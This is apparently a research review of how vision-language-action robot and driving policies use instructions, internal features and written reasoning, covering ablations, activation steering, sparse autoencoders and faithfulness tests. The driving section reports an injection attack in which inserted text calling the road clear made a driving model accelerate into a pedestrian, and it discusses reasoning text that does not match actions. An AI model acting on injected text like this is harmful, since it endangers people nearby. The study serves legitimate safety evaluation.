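A policy that replays the movement associated with a scene should do equally well without an instruction. Grant and colleagues tested this on LIBERO. Each table cell gives the success rate in per cent, first with the correct instruction and then with an empty one.

| Model | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91 → 32 | 91 → 55 | 86 → 57 | 93 → 6 |
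| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 → 96 | 92 → 58 | – | 98 → 12 |
| X-VLA | 100 → 60 | 98 → 48 | 88 → 28 | 94 → 10 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93 → 70 | – | 83 → 67 | 97 → 0 |
| SmolVLA | 89 → 0 | – | – | – |

In LIBERO-Goal, a policy without an instruction can only guess among ten tasks. The four models tested this way succeeded in 0 to 12 per cent of rollouts, about what guessing would give. In the other suites, a policy could in principle ignore the instruction and succeed just as often. OpenVLA-OFT nearly does so on LIBERO-Object, but π0.5 loses two-thirds of its successes there when the instruction is removed.

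Part of that loss may come from the unfamiliar input disrupting the policy, since an empty instruction never occurred in training, rather than from the missing meaning. SmolVLA failed all 500 rollouts with an empty instruction on LIBERO-Object, and all 12 in a smaller test with empty, one-token or irrelevant text, although the scene identifies the task. A version of SmolVLA trained for MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, succeeded on 82 per cent of easy tasks with no instruction, compared with 85 per cent normally. Zhou and colleagues found that a policy given a string of random letters still went to the salad dressing in a LIBERO-Object scene. Whether a policy tolerates missing text therefore depends on the model and its training data as well as on the scene. The figures for π0.5 and SmolVLA are also less reliable than 500 rollouts would suggest, because all 50 rollouts of each task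 began from the same arrangement.

These results replace the earlier claim by Grant and colleagues that "vision completely dominates language". That claim rested partly on an experiment in which π0.5 received no instruction but acted almost normally once the researchers injected backbone activations from an ordinary run. But the ordinary run had the correct instruction, and image tokens in π0.5's backbone attend to the text, so the injected activations could have carried the instruction.

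The probe that identifies the type of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy doesn't show whether the policy follows the instruction or replays a path either. An empty instruction, a prohibition and an ordinary command differ in length and opening words, so a probe can tell them apart without any information about which object the policy should fetch. Grant and colleagues report such accuracy for every model that takes instructions, but their table of probe results lists this test only for π0.5.

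### Changing one word at a time

Wulff and Cangelosi made smaller changes to the instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured how strongly each change affected the predicted movement. Reversing a direction, such as by changing "left plate" to "right plate", had some of the largest effects in both models. An empty instruction also had a strong effect. Synonyms and more general words, such as "fruit" for "apple", had little effect.

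Changing the instruction to name an object that wasn't in the scene had one of the weakest effects, though it was expected to have a large one because it makes the task impossible. In GR00T N1.7, it had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real object, and in π0.5 it had less effect than changing the verb.

If a policy searched the image for the named object, a request for something that isn't there should disrupt it. The weak effect is therefore evidence that these policies don't always search, but the experiment has two limitations. The scenes in LIBERO-Long usually identify the task, so the policy may be able to choose the right object without its name. The tests also used random moments from the demonstrations, and at many of these the hand would already be carrying an object or closing in on it. The policy could then work out the next movement from the images, whatever the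 instruction called the object.

The strong effect of directional words fits the results for empty instructions. With two plates on the table, the image alone doesn't show which one the operator wants, so the model has to use the word, though it may not use it correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi say their findings agree with the earlier claim that fine-tuned policies are effectively vision-only, but the strong response to an empty instruction fits the newer, graded figures better.

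Two studies disagree more directly about object names. Grant and colleagues changed the object's name in the instruction but kept the scene the same, and found no significant difference in where π0.5's hand ended up. In tests by Zhang and colleagues that asked for a different object, π0.5 usually went to where that object had been in training. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues asked for objects that the policy had practised fetching, whereas a substituted name may not match any trained task. In another experiment by Grant and colleagues, giving π0.5 the instruction for a different LIBERO-Goal task reduced success on the original task from 91.5 per cent to zero, so a complete, familiar instruction clearly does affect what the arm does.

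### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

When π0.5 reaches for an object, it seems to be both following the instruction and replaying a path. The instruction can influence its actions by two routes. The action tokens can attend to the words directly, or they can attend to image tokens that have already attended to the words. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, leaving the images and the instruction unchanged, and counted how often the gripper closed on an object that had been moved.

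| Condition | Reaches to the moved object in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Image tokens can't attend to the instruction | 0 |
| Action tokens can't attend to the instruction | 64 |

The route through the image helps the arm find the object where it is now, while the direct route pulls the arm back to where the object used to be. In a familiar scene, both routes lead to the same place, so blocking the direct route did no harm.

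The attention patterns support this account. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent in π0.5. π0's attention did not shift to the new position, and neither block produced any reaches to moved objects. The original vision-language model, PaliGemma, shifts its attention to a moved object, so π0 probably lost an ability that π0.5 kept. The difference was present before fine-tuning on LIBERO, which suggests that pre-training on robot data caused it.

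Zhang and colleagues then used the two routes to correct π0.5 while it runs. At each refinement step, the program computes the velocity normally (v) and again with each route blocked. Subtracting the blocked results from v gives the contribution of the image route, v_g, and that of the direct route, v_d. The program then strengthens one and removes the other:

v′ = v + 5 v_g − v_d

To measure v_g, the program blocks attention only from the main camera's image tokens to the object names. Suppose a positive velocity moves the hand towards the object's old position, and v is 0.5. Blocking the image route gives 0.7 and blocking the direct route gives 0.1, so v_g is −0.2 and v_d is 0.4. The corrected velocity is 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.4 = −0.9, so the hand turns towards the object's new position.

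On LIBERO-Object with swapped positions, this correction raised the share of correct reaches from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent and task success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, without any training. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. In one task, π0.5 reached the moved milk in none of 50 attempts before the correction and in 46 afterwards, so the policy must already have had the information about where the milk was and the skill to reach it. The correction didn't help with barbecue sauce, whose name had attracted little attention to the right object even before the correction, so the same failure can have different causes within one model.

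### Goal and movement

Grant and colleagues propose that, in models with a separate action expert, the backbone selects the goal and the expert contains the coordinates of the movement. When they injected another task's activations into SmolVLA's expert, the arm reached for the wrong place. When they injected them into the backbone, the arm tended to stall until time ran out. Probes could also recover more about the physical state of the scene from the expert (58 per cent of the recoverable information) than from the backbone (13 per cent).

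In π0.5, a classifier could identify the goal from the backbone's activations with up to 76.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.6 per cent from those in the expert's last layer. The gap is modest, and 62.6 per cent is high enough to suggest that the expert also has information about the goal.

In a stronger test, the researchers replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of function words of the same length, in scenes that allowed several tasks. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 rollouts, compared with 139 with the real instruction. It completed 137 when the researchers kept the meaningless words but replaced the backbone's activations at the instruction's positions with their averages under the real instruction. It completed 113 when they only added a single direction to the activations in an early backbone layer, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same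 size and 2 for a direction taken from another task. Similar edits restored the chosen task in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert.

This shows that the backbone's activations can determine which task the arm performs. The researchers only tried the edit with filler text, so they didn't test whether it could override a competing instruction. They also computed each edit from successful runs in the same scene, so it restored a task the policy could already perform there and may not work for a new one.

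The coordinates appear in the backbone as well as the expert. Zhang and colleagues summarise a study by Swann and colleagues in which image tokens in π0.5's backbone contained the target's location. Copying these tokens from a run with another instruction could redirect the arm to the other object. The backbone therefore seems to supply what to do and, at least in part, where to do it, and the expert turns both into a movement. An engineer could still use the distinction between backbone and expert to make a first guess about why a robot failed. According to Grant and colleagues, a confident reach to the wrong place suggests a fault in the expert, and a failure to start moving suggests one in the backbone. But the direct route in π0.5 runs from the instruction into the expert, so the instruction could also cause a wrong reach.

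### Beyond LIBERO

Most of this evidence comes from LIBERO, whose fixed layouts make remembered places unusually useful. Injection had a much weaker effect in other simulators. X-VLA's override rate fell from 99.8 per cent on LIBERO to 54.2 per cent on tasks with a simulated WidowX arm, and SmolVLA's fell from 52.1 per cent on LIBERO to 12.4 per cent on MetaWorld.

Policies do reach for remembered places in other experiments. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) swapped the named fruit with another object in a fruit-selection task. The fine-tuned policy grasped the right fruit in 3 of 18 episodes and went to the fruit's original location in the rest. In the lock-in tests on a physical Franka arm, π0.5 also returned to the cup or door it had been trained on. The UR10e experiments cover only one model and one pair of tasks, and no study has blocked the two routes on a physical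 robot.

It is also unclear whether the movements these policies have memorized are tied to absolute coordinates in the workspace or to coordinates relative to the scene. Grant and colleagues describe them as absolute but acknowledge that they could be relative. Moving the table and everything on it by the same amount would distinguish the two, but the researchers haven't tried it. If the coordinates are relative to the scene, a factory robot could cope with a workbench that stands a little to one side, as long as the parts on it keep their arrangement.

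More demonstrations of the same layouts probably won't stop the policy from replaying a path. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal, and injection redirected the arm in all 54 rollouts at each size. They predict that more varied data would make the policy harder to redirect. Overwriting the last layers is a poor way to test this prediction, because it would determine a well-trained policy's movement too. A better test would be to fine-tune one copy on a single layout and another on many, move the objects more than 30 cm, and record where the gripper closes without injection.

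## Finding and steering features inside the policy

Copying activations from one run into another can send a robot arm to the wrong place, but it changes thousands of numbers at once. Changing a single feature is more selective. A feature is a direction in the activations that represents one property, such as "move slowly" or "the gripper is above the object". If a feature did represent slow movement, an operator could use it to slow a robot near people without retraining the policy.

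A few striking examples are not enough to justify naming a feature. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires an explanation of a vision model to be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments, and usable for making precise changes to the model's behavior. By that standard, a feature called "soup" should be active in new scenes where soup is the target and inactive when milk is in the soup's usual place. Strengthening it should send the arm to the soup wherever the soup is. Most features that researchers have named in robot policies have passed only part of such a test.

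### Neurons read as words

Häon and colleagues look for features in the feed-forward layers, where the output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the vector that the neuron adds to the output. These vectors are the same length as those the model finally turns into tokens, so the researchers can list the tokens that each neuron promotes. One neuron in π0 promotes "tough", "strength" and "toughest", and another promotes Spanish first names. The researchers examined ten neurons from each of the 18 layers and checked whether at least four of each neuron's top thirty tokens shared a pattern. They found such patterns about as often in π0 as in the original PaliGemma.

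They conclude that training on robot data repurposed fewer than 25 per cent of these neurons for predicting actions. This figure comes from reading the tokens each neuron favours, so it does not measure how the neurons affect the arm. A neuron that favours Spanish names could still push the gripper to one side. Fine-tuning also seems to leave most word associations in place. The researchers compared π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, before and after fine-tuning on DROID, and found that nearly all the significant changes involved action tokens.

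One way to steer a policy is to pick neurons that favour a word such as "slow" and fix their activations at a constant. In an experiment on LIBERO-Long, fixing "fast" neurons made OpenVLA move the robot's hand 28 per cent further on average than fixing "slow" neurons did. The standardised differences ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so at some settings the two groups hardly differed. The experiment did not include random neurons for comparison.

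The tests on a physical UR5 arm used π0-FAST, fine-tuned on 75 recordings of a toy penguin being carried at three heights and, separately, on 120 recordings of a toy seal being carried at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. Steering six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths in ten attempts, and steering six "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Steering the "high" or "fast" neurons, or six random ones, made little difference. Adding words about height or speed to the instruction had less effect than steering. In the speed test, however, the arm carried out only the unmodified policy's actions while the program recorded what the steered versions would have done, so that test doesn't show how a whole task would go with steering switched on.

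Jin and colleagues later had less success applying the same method to colours in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They used a fine-tuned π0.5 on a physical arm that had to approach red or yellow chips. Steering with "red" or "yellow" neurons gave results that overlapped with those for random neurons, while naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. This doesn't refute the UR5 results, since the model and the property were both different, but the words most associated with a neuron are evidently not a reliable guide to its effect on the robot's behaviour.

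### General and memorised features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) instead used SAEs to find the features. They trained the SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA, then compared each feature's activity with the camera images. They counted a feature as interpretable if it consistently became active with the same recognisable event or visual state. Of 120 randomly chosen features, 95 met this standard.

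An interpretable feature can still be tied to a single training episode. Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes, and memorised if it responds to a particular scene or a narrow version of a task. They labelled 30 features by hand and used them to fit two classifiers, one for LIBERO and one for DROID. The LIBERO classifier is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89n + 1.80c + 0.52m − 0.36r)

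where σ converts the sum into a probability. The feature is active in a share c of all episodes, and in those it switches on n times on average. Its average peak strength is m, and r is the share of an episode that each activation lasts. The table combines the layers they examined in each model's language network.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Features classified | General | Share general |
|---|---|---|---|
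| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied fine-tuning data leads to more general features. That direction is plausible, but the two classifiers differ in how readily they label a feature general. If a feature switches on once in every episode, briefly and weakly, the last two terms are close to zero. The LIBERO classifier gives such a feature a 0.38 probability of being general, and the DROID classifier gives it 0.79. Some of the fourfold difference between the two π0.5 models may therefore come from the classifiers.

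The LIBERO classifier also mislabels a general feature as memorised. The feature responds to the arm's starting position in 73 per cent of episodes, whatever the scene or task. Because it switches on only once per episode, the classifier gives it a 0.27 probability of being general. The true share of general features is therefore probably higher than the table suggests.

Checkpoints from fine-tuning on DROID measure the effect of further training more directly. In one backbone layer, the features' median probability of being general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps and 0.181 after 90,000. With knowledge insulation, a training method that uses a stop-gradient, it was 0.206. These differences are in the expected direction but very small, and Swann and colleagues call for a more rigorous test.

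The researchers also steered the policy by strengthening individual features. One feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. Strengthening it made the arm hover over the object without picking it up. Another is active while the arm carries something to its destination. Strengthening that one made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one case the arm pushed the basket out of the way. Each test covered three tasks, and the paper reports no success counts. Many other features with equally clear activity had little or no predictable effect.

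*Beyond Task Success* (2026) extends this approach to world-action models. It trains SAEs on a model's representations of the current image, the imagined future and the actions, and sorts the features using Swann and colleagues' four statistics and three others. These models offer another way to check a feature's name, because strengthening a feature called "grasp" should produce a grasp in both the predicted video and the arm's movement.

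### Choosing the property first

Researchers can also choose a property and look for it in the activations. Swann and colleagues summarise two such studies of OpenVLA. Lu and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to read object positions and actions, with accuracies above 90 per cent in most layers. Molinari and colleagues (2025) tested whether the activations also contain the change from one state to the next, which might indicate that the policy has an internal model of the world. Success would be suggestive but not conclusive, because the robot's next action largely determines the next state. A probe could therefore recover the change from the planned movement even if the policy did not predict its consequences.

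Buurmeijer and colleagues use probes to steer as well as to read. They fit a linear probe to a property such as how high the arm will lift an object, then make the smallest change to the activations that brings the probe's estimate within a chosen range:

u = (limit − ŷ) w / ‖w‖²

Here ŷ is the estimate, w holds the probe's weights and u is the correction.

Suppose a layer has two activations, x = (1, 2), and the probe has w = (0.03, 0.04) and no constant term. The estimated lift is 0.03 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.11 metres. If the limit is 0.10 metres, the correction is

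u = −0.01 × (0.03, 0.04) / 0.0025 = (−0.12, −0.16)

The new activations are (0.88, 1.84), and the estimate becomes exactly 0.10. If the original estimate had been 0.09, the program would have changed nothing, whereas a fixed steering vector would have lowered it further. But the formula guarantees only the probe's estimate. The arm may still lift the object 11 cm if later layers set the height using information the probe doesn't capture.

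The method kept π0.5's lift below 10 cm or above 20 cm much more often than the unmodified policy did, with about 1 per cent more computing time. The researchers also tried to influence which part of an object the robot grasped and which of two objects it picked up. The table gives the percentage of rollouts with the preferred choice, based on 100 rollouts for the simulated bottle and 50 for each physical task.

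| Preferred choice | Unmodified | New prompt | Häon's method | Probe correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base, simulated | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Banana, not metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The mug result is impressive because the researchers fitted the probe on the 50 unmodified rollouts, and only seven of those used the handle. The two perfect scores warrant more caution because fifty successes in fifty attempts are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 per cent, and to succeed the robot only had to handle the right object, not finish the blender or oven task.

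### Features tied to events in the movement

Jin and colleagues looked for features that change at important moments in a task. To find these moments, they reduced the hand's path to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, reproduce it to within a set error. These points often fall where the arm stops to grasp something or turns towards its destination. Using the images, the robot's state and its progress through the task, they grouped similar moments from different rollouts. They then scored each SAE feature by how closely its activity around these moments resembles a spike, a step up or a step down. A feature that switches on as the gripper closes scores highly, while one that stays constant scores zero.

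To test whether the policy needs these features, they switched off one at a time and ran the four LIBERO suites. They compared three groups of features: those that best matched events, those most active overall, and a random selection. The table gives average success rates in per cent for a selection of layers, numbered from zero.

| Layer | Nothing switched off | Event-matched | Most active | Random |
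|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, matching features to events identified some features that the policy depends on but that ranking by activity missed. In π0.5's action expert, switching off almost any highly ranked feature ruined the policy, so we learn little from the failure about the event a particular feature matched.

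### Does steering show what a feature means?

Strengthening a "lift" feature can make the arm lift higher even if the feature doesn't represent lifting, because the same effect can have other causes. The simplest check is to compare the feature with a random direction. Jin and colleagues compared weakening an event-matched feature in π0.5's action expert with changes of the same size in other directions. Success fell from 99 per cent to 77 per cent with the SAE feature, to 79.5 per cent with a direction along which the activations vary strongly, and to 89 per cent with a random direction. The SAE feature mattered more than a random direction, but a direction found without an SAE was almost as disruptive.

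Random features can even produce the intended behaviour. On each of two bowl-moving tasks, Jin and colleagues tested three features chosen by their ranking and three chosen at random. In one task, making a random feature 1.5 times as strong raised the bowl 6.1 cm higher, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 attempts. In the other task, the best result was 7.2 cm, from a ranked feature. These were the best of several candidates, so the gains may be partly luck. In a follow-up test with new starting positions, strengthening another ranked feature raised a bowl only 0.9 cm higher. A ranked feature for lifting a milk carton did no better than a random one.

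In the follow-up, the researchers also tested whether strengthening the bowl feature could start a lift. They gave the robot an unrelated instruction, and the bowl went no higher than it did without steering. The feature can apparently adjust a lift that is already part of the task, a narrower role than the name "lift" implies.

Weakening a feature can have side effects that show its name is too specific. Jin and colleagues picked features that matched an event in one task, then weakened them in that task and in a different one. In π0.5, success fell by 24 points in the original task and 27 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of these features probably contribute to movements that several tasks share, such as reaching or releasing. Suppressing a feature to correct a fault in one task could therefore easily cause failures in another task.

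A feature may carry useful information even if switching it off has no effect, because other features can compensate. Switching off single features in π0.5's backbone hardly affected success, but switching off sixteen random features at once in the first layer cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 98 to 8 per cent. The features also depend partly on the SAE. At most two of the five top-ranked features matched between SAEs trained from different random starting points, although the overall rankings were similar. Swann and colleagues found that the strongest features in an episode reappeared across their SAEs, so some features are more stable than others.

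Robot data adds a further problem, since objects often appear in the same places. Suppose one activation is 1 for the banana and −1 for the fork, and another is 1 for left and −1 for right. If the banana is always on the left, the two activations are always equal, so a probe fits the data equally well whether it uses the first, the second or half of each. Steering with any of these probes might send the arm to the banana. After the two objects swap places, steering with the first probe would push the arm towards the banana, steering with the second would push it towards the fork, and steering with the mixed probe would push it towards both. Buurmeijer and colleagues don't report whether the banana and fork changed places between trials, so their perfect score doesn't establish that the probe detected the object's identity.

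The same ambiguity affects features that researchers name from examples. Swann and colleagues describe a DROID feature as responding to grasping a lid. It was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid, and in 336 others, including some where the robot had to open a pot. Once it switched on, it stayed on for an average of 99 per cent of the episode, so it can't mark the moment of the grasp. It might respond to the sight of a pot or to the type of task. Showing the robot a lidded pot and asking it to move something else would help distinguish these explanations.

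Jin and colleagues balanced the layouts in their experiment with coloured chips, so the arm couldn't succeed by always going to one side. Changing the strength of certain features, especially in the action expert's last layer, altered how closely the arm approached the named colour but didn't reliably control which colour it chose. This result is weaker than a perfect score, but it is better evidence about the role of the features because a remembered location can't explain it.

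### Changing the prompt or fine-tuning again

A new prompt is the easiest alternative to steering, and anyone can read it. It seems to work best when the policy has already learned to connect the words with different movements. Naming the colour of the chips, which was part of the robot's task, worked better than steering with colour neurons, but steering worked better for height and speed, which the UR5 instructions never mentioned. Prompts also did little to control lift height in simulation, and they raised the share of handle grasps to only 46 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the probe correction.

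None of these studies compares steering with a second round of fine-tuning on labelled examples. In the UR5 experiment, Häon and colleagues already had 25 recordings at each of three heights and had deliberately left the heights out of the instructions. They could have added "low", "medium" or "high" to each instruction and trained again without recording anything new. The resulting policy might have responded to these words as well as the steered policy responded to changes in its neurons. It might also have learned to lift high on request, which steering failed to achieve.

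For simple physical limits, an engineer may need neither method. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that clipping the commanded movement also kept the lift within its limits, although the lower limit needed a 4 cm safety margin. An engineer can check such a rule without understanding the activations. Steering is easier to justify for choices that are hard to express as a limit on movement, such as taking a mug by its handle, especially when the team can't retrain the model.

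Steering requires no further training, but the steered policy still has to be tested. In π0.5's action expert, a small change in the strength of a feature could take the policy from normal performance to near-total failure. Jin and colleagues restricted the strengths they tried on the physical arm because a badly chosen value could cause large, dangerous movements. A manufacturer would have to repeat the 299-attempt test with the steering switched on, just as it would after fine-tuning.

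## Written reasoning and predicted video as explanations

Some policies produce a written plan, marks on the camera image or a video of the expected result before the robot moves. An operator can inspect these without access to the network's activations. Developers often present them as the reason for the movement, but the same network produces both, and it may have computed the movement in a way the explanation doesn't describe.

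### How text and video reach the action expert

In embodied chain of thought, a policy writes out intermediate steps about its task and surroundings before it acts. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) used other pre-trained models to add this reasoning to existing robot recordings, which had none. The text covers the plan, the current subtask, the next motion and visual features such as where objects are. A VLA was then trained to predict the reasoning tokens, followed by the action tokens. Because the reasoning has to be text, an object's position is written as a few numbers, which a program can use to mark the object on the camera image. The action tokens can attend to this text, but also to the image itself.

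*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system with two models. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, interprets the scene and plans, and a separate VLA moves the robot. The reasoning model sends its plan to the VLA as instructions that a supervisor can read, but a VLA with lock-in may not follow them.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models generate a "chain of causation", usually one sentence that links a driving decision to its cause, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises free-form explanations for vaguely advising caution without committing the car to a decision. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the backbone processes the camera images, the car's recent movement and a prompt, then generates the sentence. Each layer of the action expert attends to what the corresponding backbone layer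 has stored about the tokens of both the inputs and the sentence. The expert can therefore use the sentence, but it can also plan a path from the images alone.

The basic training does not force the model to use the sentence when generating the path. One loss compares the generated sentence with a reference sentence, and a flow-matching loss compares the path with the recorded one. Neither measures whether the path agrees with the sentence. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes the same problem in VLAs for robot arms, whose actions may serve a different subgoal from the one in the written plan.

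DreamZero predicts video and actions together, but other systems generate the video first. In *Say, Dream, and Act* (2026), a separate action model treats the video as an example rather than a strict command, because generated frames sometimes put things in the wrong place. The robot may therefore be right to depart from the video. *iWAM* (2026) runs its video network only once and passes the intermediate activations to the policy, which is faster but leaves no finished video to watch.

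### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the action. Suppose a car slows down after generating "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing". The sentence is accurate if a pedestrian is entering the crossing, and plausible if a reader would accept that as a reason to slow down. It is useful if generating it makes the car drive better. If the car slowed because of the brake lights ahead, the sentence is not faithful, though it may still be accurate, plausible and useful.

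Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write a policy that generates text z and then an action a from an observation o as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

Because the last factor includes o, the observation can affect the action without going through the text. In their strictest definition of faithfulness, the last factor becomes π(a | z), so the observation affects the action only through the text. A single sentence probably can't hold enough information for this, since "slow down" contains neither the distance to the pedestrian nor the curve of the road. A more realistic requirement is that when the stated decision is changed, the movement changes to match.

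*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o, a general model with no special training for driving, received camera images together with false written information about the driving situation. The model correctly described the car as moving straight in its lane, but the path it predicted followed the false information. A passenger who checked the description against the road would have found no error. The paper reports the same disconnect in smaller models trained for driving.

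A model that correctly answers questions about causes may not act on those causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on which objects in a scene affect the car and on how its path should change if the scene were different. Across models, accuracy on the questions was statistically uncorrelated with the accuracy of the models' paths. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) similarly finds that training driving models to reason about alternative actions mostly changes which manoeuvres they choose and does little to ground their reasoning in the images.

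### Editing the reasoning of driving models

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the text, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the action changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision in it in three ways. Since any new wording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

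effect = distance(edited, original) − distance(paraphrased, original)

If a changed decision moves the path by 0.8 metres on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres. The table gives each effect as a percentage of how far the path moves when the cameras are blanked out. ORION's figures come from 799 scenes in one dataset, and the other figures come from 349 scenes in another.

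| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| AutoVLA | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

ORION and AutoVLA respond more to the presence of text than to its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to all three changes of decision, but deleting its reasoning has no more effect than paraphrasing it. This is probably because the images usually determine the decision, so the text matters mainly when it contradicts them. A team that ran only the deletion test would wrongly conclude that the text has no influence on this model.

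Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because the largest effect of a changed decision is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is demanding, since blanking removes nearly all information about the road, whereas the edit changes one decision. A small effect can also be desirable. For example, the car should ignore edited text that falsely describes the road as clear.

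In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted text into ORION and the Alpamayo models in the CARLA driving simulator. On an empty road, a sentence about a stopped car made Alpamayo-1.5 brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than without the sentence. ORION also responded to text, but not to its meaning. A passage that the model had generated while braking shortened its predicted travel over three seconds by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres.

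ORION's stated intentions nevertheless matched its driving more often than Alpamayo's in most of the scenarios. Its text and its path can agree because both depend on the same images, even if neither affects the other. A match between a model's text and its actions is therefore not enough to show that the text is faithful.

The experiments also show a danger of faithful reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text telling Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear and to accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle of the lane. Even with the inserted text, it always stopped for a car blocking the lane. Without the text, it stopped in every trial. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, and the model's vision probably works less well in the CARLA simulator, so Nguyen and colleagues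 treat the size of these effects as an upper bound.

In both studies, the meaning of the text affected Alpamayo-1.5 more than Alpamayo-R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between text and action. But Alpamayo-1.5 is newer and also has a stronger backbone and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Turning and braking

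Alpamayo-1.5's sentences seem to be a better guide to its braking than to its steering. Manalu and colleagues compared its unedited sentences with the resulting paths and found that the path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, about what guessing would give. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other, although the meaning of its text had little effect on the path. The test may be unfair to Alpamayo because it uses only the side on which the path ends. If a car nudges left around a truck on a road that bends right, its path could still end on the right.

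In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found better agreement on braking. They trained a separate model, TRUST, to estimate from a partly generated sentence whether the finished sentence will be correct. If the estimate is low, TRUST favours words more likely to lead to a correct sentence, without changing the driving model's weights. TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent, as judged by another AI model.

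In simulated driving, the correction also reduced the collision rate on the 300 hardest of 888 clips from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. Statements about braking more than doubled, and the total speed reduction after them nearly tripled. Since the correction changed only the text, the text must have affected the driving. Over all 888 clips, the collision rate fell by less than one percentage point, which could be chance.

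### Robot arms

The same correction made little difference to DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm policy that writes a short reasoning passage before each chunk of ten actions. Karnik and colleagues corrected its statements about whether it was holding an object, raising their accuracy from 69 to 90 per cent, but task success on LIBERO-Plus stayed at about 78 per cent over 1,509 episodes. The correction turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

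They also replaced the entire reasoning text, running 100 episodes per condition. The policy succeeded in 86 episodes with its own text, 89 with correct text, 90 with gibberish, 91 with no text, and 91 with text that reversed the intended action, for example from "grasp" to "release". None of these differences is statistically significant. The gripper commands changed in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks, but not in the direction the text specified.

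Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a much larger effect in the same policy. They used LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 episodes for each combination.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3 |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5 |
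| Wrong objects | Generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3 |

The wrong instruction had lowered success, and replacing the written reasoning with correct reasoning raised it by 48 points, with improvement on all ten tasks. The text therefore affected the robot's actions. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted a larger recovery, to within 5 to 15 points of normal success.

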